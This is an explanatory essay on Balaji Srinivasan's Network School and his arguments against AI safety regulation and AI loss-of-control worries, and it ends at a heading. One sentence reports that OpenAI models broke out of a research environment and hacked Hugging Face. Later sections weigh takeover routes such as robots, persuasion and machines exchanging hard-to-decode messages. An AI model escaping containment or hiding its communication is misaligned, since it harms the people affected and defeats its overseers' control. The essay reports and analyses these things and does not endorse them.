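# Balaji Srinivasan, the Network School and the case against AI regulation

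## What is the Network School, and why did Srinivasan found it?

Balaji Srinivasan is a technology investor and writer who opposes safety regulation of artificial intelligence. He founded the Network School, a residential community for engineers, company founders and remote workers. He earned his degrees, including a doctorate in electrical engineering, at Stanford University and co-founded Counsyl, a genetic-testing company. The biographical note on tim.blog (2021) also lists a second start-up, Earn.com, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought, and a 2013 online course that reached more than 250,000 students. He was a general partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that he became Coinbase's chief technology officer in 2018 and left a year later. He published his book *The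 Network State* in 2022.

Srinivasan uses "network state" to mean an online community that acquires land, governs itself and seeks diplomatic recognition. He wants the school to help start such communities. Some other terms recur in the argument over his views on AI. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a hostile label for people who want to slow or restrict technology. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve an interest group, often established firms, instead of the public. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

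### The case for leaving

The idea behind the school predates it by about a decade. In a 2013 speech, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, Srinivasan drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who had observed that people in a declining organisation can either complain and try to reform it or leave. Srinivasan favoured leaving, or "exit", which for him included founding a company, copying an open-source project and taking it in a new direction, and emigrating. All of these let people reduce the influence of bad policies on their lives without going into politics.

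Srinivasan called the United States "the Microsoft of nations", meaning that it was obsolete. The Deccan Herald noted that he thought people could already make small exits, including unregulated digital currency, hotels and guns. Hazlitt's *The Virtual Expatriates and Exurbanites of Silicon Valley* quoted his description of the large exit as "an opt-in society, outside the US, run by technology". He promised that the experiment would not affect anyone who preferred to stay under the "Paper Belt", his name for the older centres of American power such as Washington and New York.

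Nine years later *The Network State* gave a procedure in seven steps:

1. Start an online community (a "startup society") under a founder whom people choose to follow.
2. Organise it so that the members can act together for their common benefit.
3. Hold meetings in person, longer and larger each time, and build an internal economy on cryptocurrency.
4. Pool money to buy apartments, houses and eventually towns.
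5. Link the scattered properties into a "network archipelago", which members enter with a cryptographic passport.
6. Run a census on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that sceptics can check the society's population, income and property.
7. Negotiate recognition from at least one existing government, and widen the society's sovereignty from there.

Srinivasan thinks the society must come before recognition. In the chapter *On Network States*, he compares recognition to a stock-exchange listing, which people hope to get one day when they found a start-up. The society also needs what he calls a moral innovation, a principle that its members think good and the rest of the world thinks bad, or the reverse. His examples range from "sugar bad" to the revival of a traditional religion. He thinks communities with a mission outlast those that people join for money, and cites the early American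 colonies, where by his account the religious settlements survived winters that destroyed the commercial ones.

None of this is chiefly about AI, and the essays with which he launched the school in 2024 and relaunched it in 2025 do not discuss AI regulation. The connection is an inference, though not a difficult one. Put together, the speech and the book support an argument like this:

1. Whoever writes the law decides what software may run. Engineers, data centres and users all sit on some state's territory, so law lies underneath computing much as an operating system lies underneath an app.
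2. Reforming that law from inside is slow and uncertain, so leaving beats lobbying.
3. Moving to another state only swaps one lawmaker for another. People who are serious about technology therefore need, in the end, a jurisdiction of their own.

Many companies accept the first two steps and look for a lenient regulator. Srinivasan differs from them by also accepting the third, and the school's history is most directly relevant to that step.

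### The school in Malaysia

Srinivasan announced the school in August 2024 in an essay, *The Network School* (2024). His reasons were partly personal. His father came from a desperately poor country and succeeded once he had the chance, and Srinivasan wanted to find other "dark talent", capable people whom established institutions overlook. He thought American universities no longer did this well and cost too much for most of the world.

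The pilot ran for 90 days, from 23 September to 23 December 2024. The announcement placed it on "a beautiful island near Singapore". The island was Forest City, a development that the Chinese company Country Garden had planned for 700,000 people on reclaimed land in the Malaysian state of Johor. By Ang's figures, about 15 per cent of it is finished and about 1 per cent is occupied. The school operated in a hotel there.

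Rent was $1,000 a month with roommates or $2,000 alone, and food was extra. Srinivasan summed up the daily plan as learn, burn, earn and fun. Members would solve an assigned problem and receive a non-transferable digital token as proof. They would train with a coach, on a regime Srinivasan set up with the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, and compete for $1,000 daily prizes for open-source code or AI-made content. They would have the rest of the time free.

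He also said he wanted applicants who admire Western values but see that Asia is rising, and who expect the next world order to centre on the internet instead of on Western institutions or the Chinese state. They should understand that Bitcoin succeeds the Federal Reserve, that only encryption truly protects people from unreasonable searches, and that cryptography can renew democracy. The only belief about AI he listed was that it "can deliver better opinions than any Delaware magistrate". (Delaware's courts settle disputes for the many large American companies that have their legal home there.) He did not mention whether AI might be dangerous. A later call, *The Network School Fellowship*, asked for classical liberals, centrists and other pragmatists, and ruled out ultranationalists and socialists.

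Srinivasan reported in *Network School 2025* (2025) that more than 4,000 people from over 80 countries applied for 128 places. In his review of the pilot, he wrote that fitness, fun and community had worked, and that most members stayed for the whole period they had booked. He thought the teaching and the prizes had gone less well, because easy tasks bored the serious engineers and hard ones put off everyone else.

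The second version of the school opened on 1 March 2025 with 256 places and a year-long term. Srinivasan planned hackathons on tools such as Solana (a blockchain), Midjourney (an image generator) and Ollama (a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer). The price settled at $1,500 a month with roommates, and according to Network School's *Prakhar Gupta Xperience (PGX)* this now covered meals and the gym as well as a bed. Ang reports that participants told the Straits Times similar programmes in Silicon Valley and the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much.

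From there he meant to build a permanent campus nearby for 1,024 or more members, publish the blueprints so that anyone could copy it, and fund the best of the members who went on to start their own societies. The school later grew to several hundred guests at a time, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Japan Times found them in a "hotel-turned-campus", writing software, eating Australian ribeye and studying how to create new sovereign states. In *No Country for Tech Bros*, the journalist Venis (2026) describes travelling from New York to Singapore in October 2025 for Srinivasan's annual conference, which was open to anyone, but being unable to get into the school.

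### Closure, and the move to Kazakhstan

In the spring of 2026, relations with the Malaysian government looked good. Srinivasan met officials in April, showed them a redesigned version of the country's visa application site and suggested fast-track visas for his members, according to Malay Mail's *'Network School' project in Johor by ex-Coinbase tech chief draws govt interest* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, toured the campus on 17 April and praised it in an online post. Critics asked why a minister was endorsing a man with Srinivasan's ideas about alternative government, and the post later disappeared.

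The trouble started on 10 July, when an advertisement again described the school as being on a man-made island near Singapore. Social media users worked out that the island was Malaysian. The same day a pro-Palestinian group accused the school of bringing in Israelis, and others alleged that they had entered on second passports. Malaysia does not recognise Israel and generally bars holders of its passports. In 2023 Srinivasan had described the network-state strategy of gathering land and seeking self-determination as "tech Zionism", which made matters worse. He asked to see the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and threatened to freeze investments in Malaysia, but neither move worked.

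Ang gives the most careful account of what followed. The official inquiry found no violations involving travel documents. But on 21 July the Iskandar Puteri City Council revoked the school's business licence, saying the school had breached its licensing conditions and was using premises licensed as an office for something else. The council also withdrew the advertising licence and ordered all activity to stop from 22 July. Malaysia's foreign minister said the authorities had told one dual American-Israeli citizen to leave the country, and the US State Department summoned the Malaysian ambassador.

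The school may well have breached an office licence by hosting lodgers, gym classes and lectures in a hotel. But it had operated there since 2024, and a minister had toured it in April without anyone publicly raising the issue. The council probably would not have examined the licence that week without the uproar. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, more or less conceded this by speaking of security and sovereignty when he announced the decision.

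On 22 July, the day after the revocation, Srinivasan was in Kazakhstan signing a five-year memorandum with its Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The two sides agreed to organise international events and hackathons. Srinivasan promised "a haven for global techno-optimism" (the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress), with faster visas and easier relocation for companies. Birbayeva (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub* that on 27 July he and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, discussed a larger, privately financed "Network City" in the Burabai area, with a later extension to Alatau City.

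The Kazakh branch opened at the start of September with a ceremony at Alem.ai, the state's AI centre in Astana. The minister for AI attended, according to Astana TV's Kazakh-language report, *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). Birbayeva (2026) reported in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received Srinivasan on 4 November, welcomed the launch and thanked him for investing in an AI film festival. Tokayev also gave him the Dostyk order, second class, for his contribution to AI and innovation in the country, according to Брынюк's (2026) Russian-language report, *Президент наградил орденом основателя Network School Баладжи Шринивасана*.

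In early December 2026 Network School gave its address as the fifth floor of Astana Hub, the government-backed technology centre. Network City is still a proposal. Members of the school get a room, three meals a day, desks, a gym and tutors for their children. They can also sit a proctored exam, and the school promises to help those who do well find technology jobs. Its website does not list the number of residents.

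### What the move did to the argument

Exit is one part of Srinivasan's thinking that the record supports, at least for the organisation. The school opened in Astana about six weeks after it closed in Johor, and few universities or companies could change countries that quickly. One member, whose post the school reprints, wrote that the restarted school was "even better" and that the Kazakh government's support was "next level".

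It is not nearly as good for the third step, the need for a jurisdiction of one's own. One could read the closure as proof that Srinivasan was right, because a community without sovereignty lasts only as long as its hosts allow, and a city council can end it in a day over a licence. I expect his supporters read it that way.

But the school may be unable to get the sovereignty it needs, and moving has not brought it any closer. Its memorandum with a ministry covers hackathons and does not grant diplomatic recognition. Kazakhstan issues the faster visas and can stop issuing them.

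Srinivasan predicts this in his book. He expects recognition only once a society has millions of citizens and billions in income, and the school had several hundred guests. The archipelago of step five should also limit the damage, since a society with twenty sites can survive losing one, but the school had not reached that step when the council acted. The events in Malaysia therefore do not refute the seven steps, but they do count against the hope that a community can enjoy some of the benefits of sovereignty before completing them.

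Srinivasan's own comparisons suggest a more modest model. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States* (2026), he and Horowitz, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, drew a parallel with Shenzhen, where China tried out new economic rules without rewriting the whole system. Shenzhen was never sovereign, since Beijing created the zone and could have closed it. Forest City was also part of a special economic zone, between Johor and Singapore, but that did not protect the school.

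Oddly, too, little of the school's programme needed new law, since coding, weightlifting and guest lectures are legal nearly everywhere. The school has not yet tried to do anything with AI that a regulator elsewhere forbids, so it has not tested whether a friendly host would allow it. Birbayeva notes that Kazakhstan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which it hopes to help shape global AI governance.

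### Critics, and the answer from consent

Karpf, in *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, calls the book's ideas "stunningly undercooked" and likens the network state to Galt's Gulch with a blockchain, referring to the hidden valley where the industrialists of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* withdraw. Hillis, who writes from inside online communities, makes a narrower complaint in *Functional local & network sovereignties*. Srinivasan still ties sovereignty to territory and to recognition by existing states, and Hillis wants to move beyond both. The events in Johor lend that complaint some weight, because a host government controls both land and recognition.

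The political criticism is harsher. The Nerd Reich's *Malaysia Crushes Network School. Balaji Flees to Kazakhstan* treats the movement as a cult and a colonial project that would replace nations with territories under corporate rule. Its main example is Próspera, a settlement in Honduras whose backers are suing the Honduran government for nearly $11 billion. This description goes too far for the school, which rented space in a largely empty development and claimed no authority over Malaysians, but it is harder to dismiss as an account of where the book is heading. Venis adds that by 2025 people in the movement were drafting proposals for "Freedom Cities" on American federal land and flying to Mar-a-Lago to promote them, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 promise of an exit that needed no politics.

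Srinivasan's answer, in *On Network States*, rests on consent. Everyone in a startup society has applied to join and signed a "social smart contract", an agreement in code that gives the administrators limited power over members' digital accounts and access to buildings. A member who misbehaves might, after an online trial, lose a deposit or be locked out of buildings for a while. The surrounding country's police handle physical crime until the society wins recognition. Anyone may leave at any time and found a rival society. He contrasts a "51% democracy", in which a bare majority can outvote the rest, with a "100% democracy", in which everyone has chosen to be there. He argues that any form of government is internally legitimate if the governed consent, just as Ford may run itself however it likes as long as its employees signed up and can quit.

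This is a serious reply to the charge of tyranny over members, provided that they can leave easily and have somewhere else to go. It does not answer the people who objected in Johor, who had signed nothing. Their complaint was about what a community with its own foreign policy and theory of sovereignty might do to the country around it, and the consent of its members has no bearing on that. Srinivasan treats acceptance by the outside world as "an empirical question more than an ethical one".

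Outsiders matter even more with AI. Members of a startup society can agree among themselves to run a risky model, but if they publish its weights, or if it attacks somebody's computers, the effects reach people who never joined. Srinivasan allows for such a case in his discussion of Ford. He writes that the logic of consent gets "trickier" with a company like Google, which most of the world cannot fully opt out of, and that outsiders might want some say in what goes on inside it. He sets this case aside as an exception, but a sufficiently powerful AI system would fall under it.

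## Why does Srinivasan oppose AI safety regulation?

Srinivasan gave his fullest case against regulation on 11 December 2023, in Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, a long interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz. Six weeks earlier President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which set out a federal response to the risks of AI, and Srinivasan treated it as the start of something much worse. He jumped between subjects a good deal, but his remarks fit together as an argument:

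1. Governments want control of AI. They talk about safety because it gets them control.
2. Even a sincere government would need a record that justified trusting it, and the US and Chinese governments' record on pandemics and war disqualifies them.
3. A small rule sets a precedent. Officials build on it until they have a "software FDA", an agency that approves software as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.
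4. Washington can bind only the developers within its reach, and developers elsewhere will carry on.
5. Safety regulation will therefore choke American AI without making anyone safer.

The argument also relies on his doubt that AI could escape human control any time soon. If it could, a rule that slowed the leading companies might be worth having even if a bad government imposed it.

### Control and the government's record

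Srinivasan told Labenz, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." As evidence, he said that the US government had "literally funded the COVID virus in Wuhan, credibly alleged", that it had risked nuclear war with Russia over eastern Ukraine, and that nobody had lost a job over either.

The first of these is an allegation about the pandemic's disputed origin. US health agencies did pay for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through a non-profit in New York. Nobody has shown that this or any other laboratory work produced the pandemic virus, and US intelligence agencies disagree about whether it came from a laboratory or from animals. Srinivasan, who has worked in genomics, thinks the genetic sequence suggests engineering. He dropped the qualifier "credibly alleged" as he talked, and by the second hour he was describing the two governments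 as "responsible for killing millions of people".

If Srinivasan is right that the virus escaped from a state-funded laboratory, then somebody supervised dangerous research too loosely, which is an odd reason to want less supervision. He answers that the funder of the research was also its supervisor. That is a fair complaint, but it mostly supports making inspectors independent of the people they inspect.

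Labenz replied more convincingly that, although he also thought a laboratory leak quite likely, nobody would respond to one by sending every home in the world a kit for engineering pathogens. He said that spreading powerful AI as widely as possible looked rather like that. Srinivasan agreed that "just because a is bad does not mean that b is good". He then fell back on his experience as an investor, saying that ten founders may pitch a social network in the same words, but only one of them is running Facebook. He could imagine a government competent enough to regulate AI well, but "it wouldn't be this government".

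Srinivasan's argument from competence is stronger than the one about motives, which he could drop without losing much. Bad outcomes are weak evidence of bad intentions, since carelessness produces them too. But an argument from competence has to compare the government with the alternatives, and he overstates his when he calls everything the federal government does a failure. The same government oversees commercial aviation, which is extremely safe.

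### From a reporting rule to a "software FDA"

The 2023 order required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. They had to describe the training run, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23. Nobody needed permission to train a model of any size, so Srinivasan was wrong to call this a "compute ban".

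Srinivasan was more interested in how the regulation would expand. "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy," he said. "It's literally how things work." He expected people to object that the threshold was very high, and compared it to the first American income-tax form, which was simple and applied only to the very rich. He said that fear of nuclear terrorism had led to airport security queues, and that fear of "terminators" would lead to a million rules about who may set up a server.

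For a while this looked like a poor forecast. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration that tried to win a race with China by removing obstacles to AI, including regulation it thought burdensome. States kept legislating, but mostly about disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported.

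On June 4, 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require outside audits of the most advanced developers, with possible fines, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. On June 12, the executive branch went further without any new law, sending Anthropic an export-control directive concerning two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

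The restriction was temporary, but *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it an escalation in the use of export controls and told companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. The restriction is also the best evidence so far for Srinivasan's first premise, because a rule based on citizenship controls who may have a model without making the model itself safer. One can still defend the rule as a security measure, since a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous in some hands than in others.

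By December the federal government was doing a fair amount of what he had predicted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also compare three bills before Congress, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

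- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government-set standards before release.

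The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The most obvious input is computing power, so a bill now exists that could authorise something like the ban Srinivasan wrongly saw in the 2023 order. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE draft would take 18 months to come into effect.

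Srinivasan predicted the outcome well, but he was less accurate about how it would come about. In a slippery slope, the first rule helps to bring about the later ones. Here the first rule had been out of force for about 17 months when the June directive was issued, under export-control powers that are much older than either. The main change in between was in the technology. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability persuaded him that disclosure rules were no longer enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Lawmakers who tighten rules after something like that are responding to evidence, and would probably have done so even if Biden had never signed anything.

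The testing centre, CAISI, is the main exception. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at about the time of the order, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. Under the SAFE draft, this small advisory office would gain power over the pace of AI development, which is how Srinivasan expects bureaucracies to grow.

### Would an approval agency be so bad?

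Srinivasan assumes that his audience dislikes the FDA. Amodei, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, partly agrees with him. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also writes that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because the system assumes that most candidates do not work. He writes that AI will overwhelm this system unless it is reformed.

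His own proposal for AI borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This would address the worry about a million rules, as long as the list of dangers stays at four.

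Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that tight control can be cheap. Makers and sellers of controlled drugs must register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must log each sale, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. But this doesn't address Srinivasan's objection, because those rules cover the sale of drugs that are already approved and he fears the wait for approval.

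With AI, even a few weeks' wait could be expensive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, made this case in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted two weeks after the June directive. A company recovers much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," Ball wrote, and he argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the government's actions against the industry confirmed fears he had first considered seriously in 2023, when Srinivasan evidently had similar worries.

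### The nuclear comparison

Srinivasan's favourite precedent is nuclear power. The United States got the weapons but missed out on most of the cheap energy, which he calls the "worst of all worlds". He blames the rules of the early 1970s, especially the ALARA principle, which requires radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that whenever a nuclear plant becomes cheaper than the alternatives, its owner can afford more safety, so regulators can call more safety "reasonable" and keep demanding it until the cost advantage is gone.

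Srinivasan exaggerated when he said "we don't have nuclear submarines", since the US Navy has had them since the 1950s. He presumably meant civilian vessels, because he went on to mention cruise ships and trains.

The mechanism is plausible, and regulation looks like a substantial cause of the rise in costs, but it does not explain all of it. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of American plants over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workforce. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. Labour productivity on recent projects fell far below industry expectations. Some of the soft costs probably trace back to regulation, because changing a rule halfway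 through construction forces redesigns and leaves crews idle.

How far this applies to AI depends on timing. A reactor takes years to build, so the rules can change during construction, while an evaluator can test a finished model in weeks. But a reactor earns money for decades and a frontier model, if Ball is right, for months, so a short delay could cost an AI company proportionately as much as a long one cost a utility.

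Srinivasan's complaint about nuclear technology was that the state kept the dangerous military version and restricted the useful one. Kahn, who favours regulation, considers exempting AI models built for national security from safety rules, but says this is probably a bad idea. Such an exemption would closely reproduce the nuclear outcome.

### Too weak and too strong

Srinivasan seems to contradict himself about how strong Washington is. He describes it as a failing power that cannot clean the streets of San Francisco, and compares asking it to regulate AI to asking the Soviet Union in 1989 to regulate the internet. Yet he also expects it to strangle the American AI industry.

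Srinivasan argues that a declining state will have "more power over fewer people". In his view, a policy needs armed officials to enforce it, and it stops where other armed officials refuse to do so. Within its borders, a declining state can still do whatever it likes to a company with a known address. This connects his opposition to regulation with the argument for exit and sovereignty behind the Network School. He expected Chinese developers to push ahead under their own government. He also expected a third group, funded by cryptocurrency wealth and often based in India, to train models on films and books without regard to American copyright or limits on computing.

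The events of June 2026 fit only part of this. Washington had plenty of power over one company, which disabled two models on the day the directive arrived. But the directive was meant to cut off foreigners, many of them living abroad. As long as the strongest models run on American companies' servers, a rule that binds a few firms in California affects users everywhere, and "fewer people" badly understates its effect.

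What other governments did next supports Srinivasan's argument better. Kahn reports that Britain began to assess the damage from losing access to American models, and that it points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI as its remedy. If many countries do the same, American rules will cover a shrinking share of the world's AI, as Srinivasan predicted. This will take years, and a safety rule could do a lot of good or harm in the meantime.

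He also thought it incoherent for the US government to cut off China's chips in order to stay ahead while slowing down its own developers. This is less incoherent than he suggests, because a country with a lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, and denying a rival chips is one way to increase that lead.

### Who captures the regulator?

Opponents of AI regulation often call it regulatory capture, and they use the phrase for two different accusations. One is that the leading AI companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The other is that officials and licensed professions use fears about safety to protect their own position.

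In 2023 Srinivasan mainly made the accusation against officials and professions. He told Labenz that doctors and lawyers were overpriced and had strong lobbies, and that AI would break the licences that keep their fees high. He said officials remembered how much social media had disrupted them and wanted to "freeze the current social order in amber". He called people who sincerely worried about AI safety "useful idiots" for this coalition. He portrayed AI companies as fools, saying that Silicon Valley "lobbied for this regulation that is going to come back and choke it". This is nearly the opposite of claiming that Silicon Valley would profit from the regulation.

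If the professions were behind AI regulation, as Srinivasan argues, the rules proposed since then should restrict AI that practises medicine or law. Amodei's four dangers have nothing to do with either, and the three bills in Congress deal with dangerous frontier models. The Trump administration, which took the June action, is also unlikely to be acting for the liberal professionals Srinivasan had in mind. His theory fits narrower state laws better. In August 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy and left the work to licensed humans. The safety concern may be real, but the licence-holders plainly benefit.

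The accusation against the companies was central to a public row in August 2026. Kahn's account of the row does not mention Srinivasan. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a host of the podcast and Trump's former AI adviser, repeated his view that Amodei uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that this harms start-ups and open-source models.

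Amodei replied that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks answered that any such agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that waiting for its approval would delay models while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while his own side sees that power as a reason not to concentrate control of it.

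The exemptions are a good answer for small companies, but they are less help to a developer that is large enough to be covered and gives its models away. Amodei's essay would have the government block unsafe models or reverse their release, and nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model once strangers have copied it. He says he wants rules that leave room for such models, though it is hard to see how a recall power could treat open and closed models equally.

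A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic is further evidence that the company seeks influence over the rules, in a way neither side dwelt on in August. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants much stronger regulation, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If this is regulatory capture, it is the ordinary kind, in which a company asks for gentler treatment. The safety movement also does not seem to be working for the companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

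Kahn replies to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find compliance easier than family businesses do, but the public is better off with food-safety law. Most people also support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

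The restaurant example shows that regulation does not always kill competition, but restaurants are an easy case because they are cheap to open and no inspector has to approve each new dish. Amodei's comparison with aircraft is closer to AI but less reassuring, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. Much of that concentration comes from the enormous cost of designing an airliner, which certification increases. Frontier AI is already similarly expensive to develop, so an approval agency would probably not create the concentration that Sacks fears, though it could make that concentration harder to undo.

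## Why does he expect AI to stay under human control?

In nearly all his arguments against regulation, Srinivasan assumes that people will keep controlling AI. Labenz pointed this out in the 2023 Cognitive Revolution interview. He said that people who worry about AI safety would still see a future in which Americans sue Indian AI firms over copyright as a normal world. If AI systems became as robust as people, ran faster and could do whole jobs, perhaps even a chief executive's, most of Srinivasan's analysis would no longer hold.

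Srinivasan told Labenz that he couldn't call it "completely impossible" for AI to escape human control, and that civilisations might one day organise themselves around an AI brain. But he thinks this is a long way off, for reasons that range from robotics to pure mathematics.

He returned to the subject in 2025, first in a list of short remarks published in June in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025) and then in an essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The interview was largely about whether AI could kill everyone, while the essay offers thoughts he finds "economically useful". In the essay he describes "constrained AI", which has four limits: it costs money to run and faces competition from rivals; it can't solve some equations; it needs people to instruct it and check its work; and it relies on people to observe the world and type in what they see. He adds that research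 might overcome these limits.

### Amplified intelligence

Srinivasan thinks "artificial" is the wrong word and prefers "amplified intelligence", because in his view AI multiplies the ability of whoever is using it. He sees it as the latest stage of a very old process. Fire, clothes and stone tools did work that human guts, fur and teeth would otherwise have done, which left more energy for the brain. When Labenz imagined software as able as Elon Musk that anyone could copy, Srinivasan replied that a person would still be typing into it. He expected the world to get another 20 or 30 Musks, each a human working with an AI, and he was happy with that.

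Labenz answered that a programmer can put a model in a loop, give it a goal and let it plan, act and read the results with nobody typing. Such agents usually got stuck in 2023, but he thought this was because the models were weak, not because a design was missing. He also cited cases in which the human partner had become useless. Teams of people and computers used to beat computers alone at chess but no longer do. In a Google DeepMind study of difficult diagnoses, the AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. Srinivasan replied that somebody still had to write the prompt. That is true, but a person can prompt a system without understanding what it does next or being able to correct it.

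By 2025 he had a better version of the argument. He wrote that AI works "middle-to-middle", so a person has to specify the task at one end and check the result at the other. Agents, he wrote, "can't set complex goals, or properly verify outputs". He thought AI was more useful for pictures than for text or code, because a person can check a picture at a glance, while checking a long program takes a lot of work.

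This was a fair description of most AI in mid-2025, but it soon became outdated. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, as the company described in November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. A formal proof is a wall of text that is very hard to read, but nobody has to read it line by line because a program checks that every step follows.

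Srinivasan could fairly reply that a human chose the theorem, and that mathematics is unusually easy to check. No program can certify a marketing plan or a legal strategy the way it can certify a proof. His claim still holds for much office work, but no longer for agents in general, and the exceptions include some very hard problems.

### Persuaded people or robots

Srinivasan's favourite question for people who fear AI is "I hit enter. What kills me?" He is asking about actuators, the physical means by which a computer's output affects the world, and he could think of only two answers.

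Srinivasan considered two ways an AI could cause physical harm. The first was by talking people into violence. He compared such people to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway, and said that governments know how to deal with terrorist cells. The second was by controlling robots. To survive without human help, an AI would have to mine ore, build data centres and generators, and defend them all against attack. He thought this would take hundreds of millions of internet-connected robots, or a billion. He said there might be enough controllable drones in 5, 10 or 15 years, but he expected their owners to hold separate cryptographic keys by then, so that no single system could seize them all.

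In the 2025 essay he wrote that killer AI "is already here, and it's called drones", and that every country was pursuing it, by which he meant that people should worry less about chatbots. But two years earlier he had told Labenz that drones had not yet reached that point, which was one of his main reasons for calm. The change weakens his point about survival less, since an armed drone can kill people but cannot run a mine. An AI that still needed human technicians would have a reason to keep some people alive, but it would not need to leave them in charge.

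His treatment of disease is weaker. He told Labenz that the human immune system is "really, really good at defending against novel viruses" because it evolved to do that. In the same conversation he said that millions of people had died from a virus that he thinks came from a laboratory. A pathogen spreads without robots, and just a few people could make and release one, and they might not know what they were making.

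Labenz proposed a third route, which he called habitat degradation. Humans hunted some large animals to extinction, but most species that died out recently did so because people took over their habitats. AI systems might do the same to people by running more and more of the economy among themselves. Models can already exchange information as long strings of numbers that humans struggle to decode, and Labenz expected companies to use this because translating everything into words is slow. He thought the chance that people would end up with no place in such an economy was high enough to take seriously.

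Srinivasan agreed that "massive economic disruption" was definitely coming, but he saw that as still the normal world, in which some people with AI make a lot of money and others lose their jobs. He pointed to farming, which employed roughly 40 per cent of Americans in 1900 and employs very few now.

The farming comparison only works if people can find other work. Farmers' children went to work in factories and offices because machines could not yet do those jobs, and Labenz was asking what happens when machines can do nearly all of them. Work also gives people power, because governments and employers put up with a lot from people whose taxes and labour they need. They may put up with less once that need is gone. Srinivasan is right that a gradual decline would leave time to respond, but much of the response would presumably be laws about AI, which he opposes.

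### Can an AI direct a crowd?

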